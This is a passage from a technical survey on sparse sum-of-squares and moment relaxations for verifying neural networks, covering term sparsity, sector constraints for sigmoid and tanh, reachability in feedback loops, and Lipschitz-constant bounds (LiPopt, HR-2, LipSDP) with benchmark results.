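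3. Enlarge the graph. One option is to complete each connected component, so that all its vertices are joined to one another. The other is to add only enough edges to make the graph chordal.
4. Keep only the matrix entries that correspond to edges or to the diagonal. This leaves one block for each component, or one for each maximal clique of the chordal graph.
5. Add the monomials that the kept entries represent to the support, and return to step 2. Stop when the graph no longer changes.

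The same rule applies to the localizing matrices, except that the product in step 2 includes the constraint polynomial, and at least one of the resulting monomials must lie in the support.

Every pass gives a valid upper bound, because the restriction requires some entries of the certificate's Gram matrix to be zero, and a certificate that meets this requirement is still valid. Later passes allow more nonzero entries, so the bound never gets worse.

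If step 3 completes the components, the final bound equals that of the full relaxation of the same order. This is because any solution of the final block problem becomes a solution of the full relaxation when the pseudo-moment of every monomial outside the support is set to zero. Since the graph has stopped changing, no entry outside the blocks represents a monomial in the support, so all those entries are zero. The full matrix is therefore block-diagonal with positive semidefinite blocks, which makes it positive semidefinite.

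In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the bound usually stopped improving within two or three passes. The first pass already matched the full relaxation on every example they tried, though no theorem guarantees this. For problems without constraints, they prove that the first pass is at least as tight as a relaxation that takes less computation and allows only squares of polynomials with at most two terms.

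The chordal option produces smaller blocks. Wang, Magron and Lasserre (2020) report in *Chordal-TSSOS* that it performs better but has no such convergence guarantee. Its blocks overlap, so filling the gaps with zeros can give a matrix that is not positive semidefinite. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 0.9, 0), (0.9, 1, 0.9) and (0, 0.9, 1) has two positive semidefinite 2×2 blocks, but its determinant is −0.62. Replacing the zeros with suitable values would make the matrix positive semidefinite, but entries that represent the same monomial may then differ, as with cliques of variables at order 2.

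One can predict the final blocks of the component version from the problem's sign symmetries, without running it. A sign symmetry is a set of variables whose signs one can flip together without changing any monomial in the objective or the constraints. Two monomials end in the same block exactly when every sign symmetry leaves their product unchanged. This holds for the standard list of all monomials up to degree d; with a shorter list, the blocks can be smaller than this rule predicts.

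### Blocks of seven and four, or a single block of eleven

The running network's objective in ±1 form is x₁ + f/2, where f = s₁x₁ + s₁x₂ + s₂x₁ − s₂x₂. We first consider f alone. At order 2, with squares replaced by 1, the graph has eleven vertices. The support consists of 1 and the four products in f.

Step 2 joins 1 to each of those four products. It also joins x₁x₂ to each of them, because x₁x₂ · s₁x₁ = s₁x₂ and similarly for the others, and it joins s₁s₂ to all four for the same reason. Among the single variables, it joins each x to each s. There are no other edges, so the graph has two components:

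- {1, x₁x₂, s₁s₂, s₁x₁, s₁x₂, s₂x₁, s₂x₂}, with seven monomials of even degree.
- {x₁, x₂, s₁, s₂}, with four monomials of odd degree.

A second pass changes nothing. The only sign symmetry flips all four variables at once, which preserves monomials of even degree and changes the sign of those of odd degree. The block of seven is enough for an exact bound on f, since 2 − f = ¼(2 − f)² and the squared polynomial contains only the constant and the four products in f.

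The chordal option depends on which edges one adds. In the larger component, every edge runs between the group {1, x₁x₂, s₁s₂} and the four products in f. Joining the three monomials of the first group to one another takes three extra edges and yields four blocks with four rows each. The best bound on f is then 4/√3, about 2.309, and the following identity proves it:

24 − 6√3·f = (√3s₁x₁ − 1 − x₁x₂ − s₁s₂)² + (√3s₁x₂ − 1 − x₁x₂ + s₁s₂)²
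 + (√3s₂x₁ − 1 + x₁x₂ − s₁s₂)² + (√3s₂x₂ + 1 − x₁x₂ − s₁s₂)².

Each square fits in one block. Joining the four products in f to one another takes six extra edges instead of three and yields three blocks with five rows each. One of these blocks contains everything needed for (2 − f)², so the bound is exactly 2. A heuristic that minimizes the number of extra edges would therefore choose the looser relaxation. In this case a second pass fixes the problem, because the three added edges bring enough new monomials into the support to restore the blocks of seven and four.

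Restoring the linear term x₁ adds edges from 1 to x₁, x₂ to x₁x₂, s₁ to s₁x₁ and s₂ to s₂x₁. Each of these edges connects an odd monomial to an even one, so the whole graph becomes one component. Completing it gives back the 11×11 matrix, with no reduction in size. However, one chordal extension has seven blocks of at most five rows, and its first-pass bound on the network is at most 1 + 2/√3 (about 2.155), compared with 2.414 at order 1.

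### Cliques first, then monomials

*CS-TSSOS* (2020) combines the two kinds of sparsity. It first splits the variables into cliques, then builds a graph of monomials inside each clique and shrinks the blocks by either option. *TSSOS* (Magron and Wang, 2021) describes a Julia library that implements the two kinds of sparsity, separately or combined. The combined method has handled power-grid and graph-cutting problems with several thousand variables.

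The running network's two cliques have seven monomials each. For f alone, the first clique's monomials split into {1, s₁x₁, s₁x₂, x₁x₂} and {s₁, x₁, x₂}, and the second clique's split in the same way. The largest block now has four rows. The bound on f is still exact because 2 − f = ¼q² + ¼r², where q and r are the polynomials from the two-clique certificate and each uses monomials from only one block of four.

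Adding x₁ to the objective merges each clique's blocks into a single seven-row block. This merging is unnecessary, because the two-clique certificate for the whole objective needs only the pair {1, x₁} and the two blocks of four. Completing connected components cannot produce these smaller blocks, because it puts any two monomials joined by a path into the same block.

Biases break the sign symmetry, as x₁ does, because in the ±1 form a unit with bias b adds the linear term bs/2 to the objective, up to its output weight. The ordinary ReLU encoding has no sign symmetry even without biases, because the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ v contain linear terms in the variables. For the running network in that encoding, the first pass puts 13 of the 15 monomials in one block and leaves x₁x₂ and y₁y₂ on their own. The second pass merges all 15. For a clique made of two hidden layers of eight ReLU units,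 the largest block has 97 rows after the first pass and the full 153 after the second.

Dense weights limit the savings even when a symmetry remains. For a sum of absolute values without biases, the objective contains only products sᵢxⱼ. If every weight is nonzero, the only symmetry is flipping the signs of all the variables together. With 100 variables of value ±1, this symmetry reduces the largest second-order block from 5,051 rows to 4,951. Substantial savings require either many zero weights or a method that may loosen the bound, such as stopping at an early pass or using a chordal extension.

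### Constraints for sigmoid and tanh

Newton and Papachristodoulou applied the combined method to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh networks. Their 2022 preprint starts from Gilbert Stengle's 1974 Positivstellensatz, which states that a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has no solution exactly when one can derive the contradiction −1 ≥ 0 from it through an algebraic identity. To prove that an output never exceeds γ, one shows that the network's constraints are incompatible with an output above γ. The theorem allows products of inequalities, but the implementation omits them, so its certificates have the Putinar form. Constant multipliers correspond to order 1 of the hierarchy and quadratic multipliers to order 2.

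For sigmoid and tanh units, the enclosing inequalities are sector constraints. A sector constraint confines the output y to the region between two lines that cross on the graph of the function. If the lines cross at input 0, where the output is λ, and have slopes α and β, the constraint is

(y − αv − λ)(βv + λ − y) ≥ 0.

For the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), the lines y = ½ and y = ½ + v/4 give a valid but very wide sector. Newton and Papachristodoulou replace it with two sectors whose lines cross away from zero. The lines of the right-hand sector cross at a chosen positive input m. One touches the curve at a point to the left of m, and the other runs from the crossing to the point on the curve at the upper limit of v. To the right of m, the curve lies below the first line and above the second. To the left, the positions are reversed, so one quadratic inequality covers both sides. The other sector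 is the mirror image, with its lines crossing at −m.

Suppose interval arithmetic places v between −6 and 6, which caps the output at 0.998. At v = 4 the true output is 0.982, but the single sector and the cap together allow any value from 0.5 to 0.998. With m = 2, the right-hand sector raises the lower limit to 0.939.

The improvement doubles the number of sector inequalities and removes term sparsity. When both lines have nonzero slope, expanding the constraint produces v², where v is a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer. With dense weights, every product of two units in that layer enters the support. In a deep network with eight units per layer, all 153 monomials of a clique in the middle of the network are then in one block from the first pass.

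### Timing and accuracy on random networks

All the test networks had random Gaussian weights. Newton and Papachristodoulou built the relaxations with the TSSOS library and solved them with MOSEK, a commercial interior-point solver, on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory. They compared the sparse method with NNPsatz, their earlier version without sparsity, and with two first-order methods, DeepSDP and its sparse successor LayerSDP. The 2023 journal version adds comparisons with two verifiers that do not rely on semidefinite programming. DeepPoly propagates linear bounds through the layers, and α-β-CROWN, which won the 2022 verification competition, combines such bounds with case splitting.

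One group of tests measured only solving time as the networks grew. In the preprint, layers or units were added until a method needed more than 1,000 seconds. On ReLU networks with one input, one output and two units per layer, constant multipliers scaled much better than DeepSDP, LayerSDP and NNPsatz. Quadratic multipliers scaled roughly as well as DeepSDP and LayerSDP in the journal version, though they were slower than DeepSDP in the preprint. α-β-CROWN scaled much like the sparse method until it ran into numerical errors above 400 layers. On sigmoid and tanh networks of the same shape, the sparse method scaled significantly better than α-β-CROWN.

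The preprint repeated the test with eight units per layer, and quadratic multipliers then scaled poorly because the cliques were larger. A pair of two-unit layers has 70 moments at order 2, while a pair of eight-unit layers has 4,845. Constant multipliers still scaled much better than NNPsatz, and DeepSDP was fast on shallow networks but slowed down more quickly as layers were added.

Another test fixed the depth at 100 layers and varied the width. For ReLU, the sparse method scaled better than DeepSDP, LayerSDP and α-β-CROWN, while NNPsatz exceeded the time limit with more than two units per layer. For sigmoid and tanh, α-β-CROWN took more than 1,000 seconds with a single unit per layer. These comparisons favour the sparse method because very deep, narrow networks suit a chain of small cliques, and because α-β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors.

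The accuracy tests used networks with two inputs and two outputs, so one can draw the set of possible outputs in the plane and compare it with the region that each method proves. Each side of that region requires its own optimization. Newton and Papachristodoulou report these solving times in seconds:

| Network | Quadratic multipliers | Constant multipliers | α-β-CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
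| ReLU, 5 layers of 8 | 688 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 0.02 |
| Sigmoid, 5 layers of 25 | too expensive | 71.0 | 38.9 | 0.05 |
| Tanh, 12 layers of 5 | 462 | 2.0 | 208 | 0.2 |

On the ReLU network, quadratic multipliers gave a region close to the true set of outputs. Constant multipliers gave the same region as DeepSDP and LayerSDP, which took 3.9 and 15.5 seconds. This is expected because splitting into cliques loses nothing at order 1. The preprint reports the same pattern on a larger network with eight layers of eight ReLU units and inputs between 5 and 15, where quadratic multipliers gave near-optimal bounds and constant ones gave DeepSDP's bounds. Going from order 1 to order 2 removed most of the remaining error on both networks, but solving took about 200 times as long on the smaller one.

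On the sigmoid network, the sparse method gave tighter bounds than α-β-CROWN and DeepPoly even with constant multipliers. It also gave tighter bounds than both on the tanh network. The preprint also reports tight bounds for a sigmoid network with ten layers of fifty units each, but that network's outputs converged almost to a single point, so the result is weak evidence about harder cases.

These are the most direct tests of a second-order relaxation on multilayer networks, but they are small. The networks with near-optimal second-order bounds had two inputs and 40 to 64 hidden units, far fewer than an MNIST classifier. None of the tests used a trained network or an image, and the preprint leaves real networks to future work. The gap between orders 1 and 2 may be different for trained weights than for random ones. The experiments also do not separate the savings due to cliques from those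 due to term sparsity. With dense weights, cliques probably account for most of the savings.

### Networks in feedback loops

Being limited to small networks matters less in control engineering, where a controller may read only a few measurements. The network repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and outputs an action, which changes the state. Reachability analysis aims to determine which states the system can enter after a given number of steps. If the system's equations are polynomial, one can add them to the network's constraints and maximize each coordinate of the next state. The resulting bounds define the set of inputs for the following step.

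Loose bounds do more harm here than in a single verification problem, because errors compound from step to step. Suppose the network from the running example controls a system with state (x₁, x₂), and both coordinates of the next state equal F(x₁, x₂)/2. If the state starts in [−1, 1]², it stays there forever, because F lies between 0 and 2 on that box. We can enclose the states at each step in a box [−c, c]², where c is half the proven upper bound on F over the previous box. The first-order relaxation multiplies c by 1.207 at every step, so c reaches 6.6 after ten steps. With the triangle relaxation, it reaches 58. The second-order relaxation of the ±1 form is exact, so c remains 1.

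In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops using Sparse Polynomial Optimisation* (2022), Newton and Papachristodoulou brought sparse certificates to this problem. Their companion paper, *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares* (2022), addresses stability, meaning whether the system settles at a desired state, and from which starting points. The usual proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is positive everywhere except at the desired state and decreases as the system runs. If the function is a polynomial, sum-of-squares certificates can establish both properties for all states that satisfy the network's constraints, with the function's coefficients as additional unknowns. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) continues this work.

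## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a network

The verification problems described so far require a new optimization for every image or every step of a feedback loop. A bound on the network's Lipschitz constant takes one computation and then applies to every input in a region. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε, the relevant constant is the largest ratio of output change to input change, where input change is measured in the L∞ norm, the largest change in any coordinate.

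Suppose the margin of a wrong class at an image x̄ is −1.2, and the Lipschitz constant of the margin is at most 8. Changing every pixel by up to 0.1 raises the margin by at most 0.8, so no such change can make the network choose that class. The guarantee is conservative because the bound covers the steepest slope anywhere in the region, and the network may be much flatter near x̄. A local constant, computed over a small box around x̄, is often smaller but holds only inside that box.

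### The steepest slope as a polynomial

Where a network F has a gradient g, its steepest rate of change for the L∞ norm is |g₁| + … + |gₙ|. This sum equals the maximum of t·g over all direction vectors t with entries in [−1, 1], since the best tᵢ takes the sign of gᵢ. The chain rule then supplies g. For one hidden layer with weight matrix A, biases b and output weights c, the quantity to maximize is

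tᵀAᵀdiag(u)c = Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢ Aⱼᵢ uⱼ cⱼ,

where uⱼ is the derivative of unit j's activation function, and diag(u) is the diagonal matrix with these derivatives as entries. A ReLU has derivative 1 when active and 0 when inactive. Each further hidden layer inserts another weight matrix and another set of derivatives, so a network with m hidden layers gives a polynomial of degree m + 1. The input x appears only in the constraints, where it determines the derivatives.

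The gradient of the running network is (u₁ + u₂, u₁ − u₂). Substituting uⱼ = (1 + sⱼ)/2 turns t·g into

t₁ + ½[s₁(t₁ + t₂) + s₂(t₁ − t₂)],

which is the ±1 form of the original maximization with t in place of x. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 2, and the first-order relaxation gives 2.414 as before. The simplest upper bound multiplies the constants of the separate layers. Here both layers have constant 2, so the product is 4.

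A ReLU has no derivative at its kink. Chen and colleagues allow the derivative there to be either 0 or 1, and prove that the resulting maximum is still a valid Lipschitz bound, but it can be larger than the true constant. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but at x = 0 both ReLU derivatives can be set to 1, which gives a maximum of 2. Any small change to one of the biases separates the two kinks and removes the discrepancy.

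### LiPopt

Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, ignore the link between the derivatives and the input. Their method, LiPopt, lets each uⱼ be any number in [0, 1], so it applies to every activation function whose derivative stays in that range, including smooth alternatives to ReLU such as softplus. For a local constant, interval arithmetic narrows some of the ranges, and a unit that stays active throughout the box has uⱼ = 1.

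LiPopt bounds the polynomial with Krivine certificates, whose factors here are uⱼ, 1 − uⱼ, (1 + tᵢ)/2 and (1 − tᵢ)/2. LiPopt-k uses products of at most k factors and solves a linear program for their weights. k must be at least m + 1, because products of fewer factors cannot match the polynomial's highest-degree terms. LiPopt-2 is exact on the running network, since products of two factors already proved the bound of 2 for the ±1 form.

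The linear programs grow quickly with the degree. A network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units gives about 1.5 million products at degree 2 and 930 million at degree 3. Latorre and colleagues reduce these numbers by giving each unit of the last hidden layer its own clique, which contains that unit and every variable with a path to it through nonzero weights. In a convolutional network the clique is a pyramid of nearby units, and its size grows as the cube of the depth. If some weights are zero, these cliques may violate the running intersection property, in which case the bounds remain valid but may no longer converge to the maximum of the relaxed problem.

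Pruned networks suit this construction. Latorre and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and removed 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. For the score of the digit 8, the largest gradient norm at 50,000 random points was 84.2, which is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. LiPopt-3 gave an upper bound of 94.6, and LiPopt-4 gave 88.3, which is within 5% of the sampled value. A first-order SDP gave 98.8, and multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gave 691.5.

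Fully connected networks are much harder for LiPopt. When *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* tried degree 3 on one hidden layer of only eight units, the software projected a running time of at least 200 hours. Degree 2 is cheaper, but it cannot exploit cancellation between positive and negative weights. The pseudo-moments P[tᵢ] = 0, P[uⱼ] = ½ and P[tᵢuⱼ] = ±½, with the sign of Aⱼᵢcⱼ, can satisfy every condition on products of two factors. The degree-2 bound for one hidden layer is therefore never less than

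½ Σᵢ Σⱼ |Aⱼᵢcⱼ|.

In the running example, this sum happens to equal the true constant. But in a wide layer with weights of random sign, no single choice of t and u can make most of the terms positive, so the true constant is much smaller than the sum.

### Exact derivatives with first-order links

Chen and colleagues keep the connection between derivatives and inputs. If v is the input of a ReLU, then u is its derivative exactly when

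u(u − 1) = 0,  (u − ½)v ≥ 0.

The equation restricts u to 0 or 1, and the inequality forces u to be 1 when v is positive and 0 when v is negative. At v = 0, both values are allowed.

The connection can change the answer. On [−1, 1], the function

D(x) = ReLU(x − ¼) − ReLU(−x − ¼)

is flat between −¼ and ¼ and has slope 1 elsewhere. Its derivative is u₁ + u₂, so treating u₁ and u₂ as free numbers in [0, 1] gives a bound of 2. Under the exact encoding, u₁ = 1 requires x ≥ ¼ and u₂ = 1 requires x ≤ −¼. Both cannot hold at once, so the maximum is 1, the true constant.

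Because v is a weighted sum of all the inputs, a second-order clique that contains this sum must contain every input. On the 784–500 MNIST network, this produces blocks of side 309,291, which rule out order 2. Chen and colleagues give each sum its own variable zⱼ, so the derivative constraints involve only uⱼ and zⱼ. The links z = Ax + b are then the only constraints that join large groups of variables. Their heuristic relaxation HR-d applies order d to small cliques built without the links, and imposes the links only at first order.

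For one hidden layer and a box of radius ε around x̄, HR-2 maximizes P[Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢAⱼᵢuⱼcⱼ] under these conditions:

- The order-1 moment matrix of all the variables x, t, u and z is positive semidefinite, with P[1] = 1.
- For each unit j, with aⱼ denoting row j of A, P[zⱼ − aⱼ·x − bⱼ] = 0 and P[(zⱼ − aⱼ·x − bⱼ)²] = 0.
- For each input i, the order-2 moment matrix of {xᵢ, tᵢ} is positive semidefinite, as are the localizing matrices of 1 − tᵢ² and ε² − (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ)².
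- For each unit j, the order-2 moment matrix of {uⱼ, zⱼ} and the localizing matrix of (uⱼ − ½)zⱼ are positive semidefinite, and the localizing matrix of uⱼ(uⱼ − 1) is zero.

On the 784–500 network this means one matrix of side 2,569 and 1,284 second-order moment matrices of side 6, plus some 3×3 localizing matrices. The later sublevel hierarchy develops the same idea of mixing orders.

HR-d gives a valid upper bound because the moments of any actual distribution on the feasible points satisfy all its conditions. It is at least as tight as the first-order relaxation, whose conditions it includes. However, the convergence theorem for sparse hierarchies does not apply, since it requires every constraint to fit inside a clique. Chen and colleagues sketch an argument that HR-d converges anyway. They reason that in the limit the pseudo-moments come from a single distribution, so a squared link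 error that averages zero must be zero everywhere.

The function D shows that the limit need not be a single distribution. Give its two units separate distributions, stated here in terms of the x that each zⱼ implies:

- For unit 1, x = ¼ and u₁ = 1 with probability 4/5, and x = −1 and u₁ = 0 with probability 1/5.
- For unit 2, x = −¼ and u₂ = 1 with probability 4/5, and x = 1 and u₂ = 0 with probability 1/5.

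Both distributions give x a mean of 0 and a mean square of ¼, so the first-order links do not distinguish them. With t = 1 and P[u₁u₂] = 12/25, the order-1 matrix is positive semidefinite and the objective is 4/5 + 4/5 = 1.6. Each clique's moments come from an actual distribution, so this solution remains feasible as d increases. The HR-d bound is therefore at least 1.6 at every order, while the true constant is 1.

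The objective multiplies tᵢ by uⱼ, but the chosen cliques never put these two variables in the same second-order clique. On the running network, HR-2 therefore gives 2.414, the same as the first-order relaxation. At x = 0 both units are at their kinks, so the constraints allow any combination of derivatives, and the fictitious first-order solution satisfies all the conditions of HR-2.

### Measurements on one hidden layer

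Chen and colleagues compared the methods in 2020 on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. The first networks had 80 inputs, 80 hidden units and random weights. A parameter s controls the width of the band of nonzero weights, so networks with larger s are denser. The table gives upper bounds on the global Lipschitz constant, with solver times in seconds, for one random network at each density.

| s | HR-2 | LiPopt-3 | LiPopt-4 | Sampled lower bound |
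|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.45 (3.14 s) | 1.55 (2.44 s) | 1.43 (128 s) | 1.05 |
| 40 | 2.05 (7.78 s) | 2.86 (10.4 s) | out of memory | 1.56 |
| 60 | 2.41 (8.61 s) | 3.85 (21.0 s) | out of memory | 1.65 |
| 80 | 2.68 (9.82 s) | 4.68 (71.5 s) | out of memory | 1.86 |

LiPopt-3 is competitive on the sparsest network, but its bound loosens and its running time grows as connections are added. Latorre and colleagues found that raising LiPopt's degree one above the minimum made its bound tighter than that of a first-order SDP in every random network they tried. Network density probably explains much of the disagreement.

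The second-order blocks contributed little to these global results. Across ten random networks per setting, the first-order relaxation of the same exact encoding gave nearly the same bounds as HR-2 and ran faster. The global bounds cover only a box of radius 10, which Chen and colleagues used to avoid numerical trouble. For local constants with ε = 0.1, HR-2 was strictly tighter than the first-order relaxation once s exceeded 40, but took about five times as long. A smaller box permits fewer combinations of active units, so constraints that tie derivatives to inputs can rule out more combinations.

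On the 784–500 MNIST network, HR-2 improved both kinds of bound. These figures are for the score of a single class:

| Region | HR-2 | First order | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 14.56 (12,246 s) | 17.85 (2,869 s) | 9.69 |
| Local | 12.70 (20,596 s) | 16.07 (4,217 s) | 8.20 |

LiPopt-3 ran out of memory in both cases. HR-2 lowered the first-order bound by 18% globally and 21% locally, but took more than four times as long. Its bounds are still 50% (global) and 55% (local) above the sampled values, though some of that gap may be because sampling missed the steepest points.

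Chen and colleagues certified images by bounding the Lipschitz constant of the score difference for each of the 45 pairs of digits over the box [−2, 2]⁷⁸⁴, which contains all the images and their allowed perturbations. The bounds ranged from 7.36 to 10.23. All 45 would take about six days to compute if each took as long as the global one in the table, but after that, certifying an image only requires comparing its scores. The method certified 98.80% of the 10,000 test images at ε = 0.01, 90.18% at 0.05 and 67.63% at 0.1.

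An earlier method by Raghunathan and colleagues certified 65% of the images at ε = 0.1, so the gain was under three percentage points. They had trained this network to keep their semidefinite bound small, which favours related methods. HR-2's advantage over LiPopt was larger on a separate 80–80 network that classified random points. At ε = 0.01, HR-2 certified 87.5% of them and LiPopt-3 certified 69.0%. At ε = 0.05, the figures were 37.2% and 0%.

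### Products of three variables

With two hidden layers, the polynomial contains terms tᵢuⱼwₖ, where wₖ is a derivative in the second hidden layer. The order-1 moment matrix has no entry for a product of three variables, and no small clique contains all three.

One solution is lifting, which introduces a new variable for each product uⱼwₖ and makes the objective quadratic again. Latorre and colleagues use it for their SDP bound. Two layers of 100 units would need 10,000 new variables, and Chen and colleagues note that no SDP solver could handle a matrix of that size. They instead add a 3×3 moment matrix for every triple, with rows for 1, tᵢ and uⱼwₖ. Because uⱼ and wₖ are 0 or 1, they can set the last diagonal entry equal to P[uⱼwₖ]. Without this constraint, the entry for tᵢuⱼwₖ would have no limit and the bound would be infinite.

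For networks with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 units, this adds 16,000 small matrices. The next table compares HR-1, which keeps everything else at first order, with LiPopt:

| s | HR-1 | LiPopt-3 | LiPopt-4 | Sampled lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 (271 s) | 0.56 (3.84 s) | 0.29 (322 s) | 0.20 |
| 40 | 1.16 (166 s) | 1.68 (4.83 s) | 0.85 (28,034 s) | 0.48 |
| 60 | 1.82 (175 s) | 3.01 (7.91 s) | out of memory | 0.61 |
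| 80 | 2.05 (174 s) | 3.57 (6.33 s) | out of memory | 0.62 |

The HR-1 bound on the densest network is 3.3 times the sampled value, a much wider gap than HR-2 had with one hidden layer. LiPopt-4 gave clearly tighter bounds in the cases where it finished, but at s = 40 it took almost eight hours. A fully connected network with the 784–300–100 shape of the earlier pruned classifier would need 23.5 million of the 3×3 matrices. A third hidden layer would raise the degree to 4 and multiply the number of terms again.

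### Equilibrium networks

Some networks replace a stack of layers with one layer that feeds back into itself. Given an input x, an equilibrium network finds a vector z that satisfies

z = ReLU(Wz + Ux + b)

and computes its scores from z. In a monotone equilibrium network, a condition on W guarantees that exactly one such z exists. Chen, Magron and colleagues (2021), in *Semialgebraic Representation of Monotone Deep Equilibrium Models and Applications to Certification*, applied the usual ReLU constraints to this equation. The unknown z appears on both sides, but the constraints are still quadratic, and there is only one layer of variables.

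The Lipschitz problem also stays quadratic. For a score with output weights c, let s hold the derivatives of the units and introduce a vector y with

y = diag(s)(Wᵀy + c).

The slope of the score in direction t is then tᵀUᵀy. The vector y propagates the slope backwards through the feedback, which avoids multiplying out a long chain of derivatives. The same method would keep the problem at degree 2 for an ordinary deep network, with one extra variable per hidden unit instead of one per pair, although the relaxation would need bounds on the new variables.

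Chen and colleagues tested an MNIST network with 87 hidden units, using only first-order relaxations. They certified images in three ways: by bounding each margin directly, by enclosing all possible outputs in an ellipsoid, and by computing one Lipschitz bound for all images. The table shows the percentage of the first 100 test images that each method certified, and the percentage on which an attack failed. The L2 norm of a change is its Euclidean length.

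| Allowed change | Direct margins | Ellipsoid | Lipschitz bound | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.1 | 99 | 99 | 91 | 99 |
| L∞, 0.01 | 99 | 92 | 24 | 99 |
| L∞, 0.05 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| L∞, 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The direct method took about 1,350 seconds per image and the ellipsoid about 500. The Lipschitz bound took about 1,500 seconds in total, but certified far fewer images under L∞ changes. Part of this gap comes from the certification test, which bounds the change in each score separately and doubles it. Bounding score differences, as in the 2020 experiments, avoids that doubling.

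Even so, computing the L∞ bound directly gave about 109 for these networks, compared with about 824 from the previous method, which bounds the L2 constant and then converts it. The two methods' L2 bounds were close, at 4.67 and 4.80.

### Lipschitz estimation in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on semidefinite Lipschitz bounds uses the L2 norm and builds on LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019. LipSDP compares two inputs and has no derivative variables. If Δv is the difference between a unit's inputs and Δy the difference between its outputs, then Δy(Δv − Δy) ≥ 0, because the slope of a ReLU between any two points lies in [0, 1]. LipSDP gives each of these inequalities a constant multiplier, so its certificates are of first order. For the running network it finds

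4(Δx₁² + Δx₂²) − (Δy₁ + Δy₂)² = (2Δx₁ − Δy₁ − Δy₂)² + (2Δx₂ − Δy₁ + Δy₂)²
 + (Δy₁ − Δy₂)² + 4Δy₁(Δv₁ − Δy₁) + 4Δy₂(Δv₂ − Δy₂).

The right-hand side is never negative, so the L2 constant is at most 2, and this bound is exact. Converting an L2 bound to L∞ multiplies it by the square root of the number of inputs. For the running network, this gives a bound of 2.83, while the actual L∞ constant is also 2. For MNIST, the factor is 28.

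Later work has mainly aimed at deeper networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that LipSDP scales very poorly to the deep, wide networks used in practice. ECLipsE replaces LipSDP's large matrix condition with a sequence of small ones, passing a single matrix from each layer to the next. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with the number of layers. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend the approach to local constants by using the input region to narrow the range of slopes at each unit. The computation grows linearly with depth, and in small regions their bounds approach the norm of the gradient matrix at the centre. Their benchmarks include several other semidefinite methods, none above first order.

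Exact computation remains limited to small networks. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) splits the input space into regions on which the network is linear and discards regions that cannot contain the steepest slope. On a wine-quality network with two hidden layers of 12 ReLU units, it computed an L2 constant of 1.74 in 37 seconds, compared with bounds of 1.84 from the "neuron" version of LipSDP and 5.86 from the product of layer constants. LipSDP can be much looser with other activation functions. On a network whose units sort their inputs in pairs, it gave 8.83, while the true value was 4.49. Some runs of the exact method had not finished after 12 or 24 hours, although none of the networks had more than 48 hidden units.

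Splittgerber's tests also showed that the "network" version of LipSDP, supposedly its most accurate, can return an invalid bound. It gave 5,895 for a network whose exact Lipschitz constant is 10,802. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* had already noted a flaw in that version and shown that the neuron version is correct.

Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, conclude that LipSDP and exact integer programming offer much stronger guarantees than estimates that require considerably less computation. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) calls semidefinite programming a leading efficient method for verifying Lipschitz bounds. The semidefinite methods that now scale to deep networks still use the constant multipliers of the hierarchy's first order, and they are faster because they divide the problem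 into layers.

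## Tighter bounds without a full second order

Relaxations between orders 1 and 2 apply the first order to the whole network and add selected parts of the second. One approach applies the second order to small groups of variables. Another multiplies known inequalities together and adds the products as constraints, which tightens the bound without enlarging the moment matrix.

### Level and depth

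Tong Chen, Jean-Bernard Lasserre, Victor Magron and Edouard Pauwels made the first approach into a general method in *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (2021). Each of its relaxations lies between two consecutive orders of the ordinary hierarchy. Two numbers control how far it goes beyond the lower order. The level l is the size of the subsets that receive higher-order constraints, and the depth q is the number of such subsets. Between orders 1 and 2, the pseudo-moments must satisfy these conditions:

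- The order-1 moment matrix of all the variables is positive semidefinite, and the usual first-order constraints hold.
- For each chosen subset, the order-2 moment matrix in its l variables is positive semidefinite.
- A monomial that occurs in several matrices has the same pseudo-moment in all of them.

If all the variables of a constraint lie in one subset, the constraint can also have an order-2 localizing matrix on that subset. The certificate for the bound may use squares of linear polynomials in all the variables, plus squares of quadratic polynomials that each use only the variables of one subset.

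Adding or enlarging subsets never worsens the bound, and a single subset that contains every variable gives the full second order. An order-2 block has only 15 rows at level 4 and 45 at level 8, compared with 5,151 for the full second order in 100 variables, so the number of blocks can be chosen to fit the available memory. HR-2, which applied the second order to pairs of variables in the Lipschitz problem, is close to a level-2 relaxation of this kind.

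The subsets of the sublevel hierarchy supplement the first-order moment matrix, so no choice of subsets can make the bound worse than the first-order one. A poor choice of cliques in a sparse relaxation can, because the cliques replace the full moment matrix. The two constructions can be combined by choosing the subsets inside the cliques.

### Choosing the subsets

A problem with 100 variables has 3.9 million subsets of size four, so a solver can use only a small fraction of them. The running network shows how much the choice matters. In its ±1 form the objective is x₁ + f/2, where

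f = s₁x₁ + s₁x₂ + s₂x₁ − s₂x₂.

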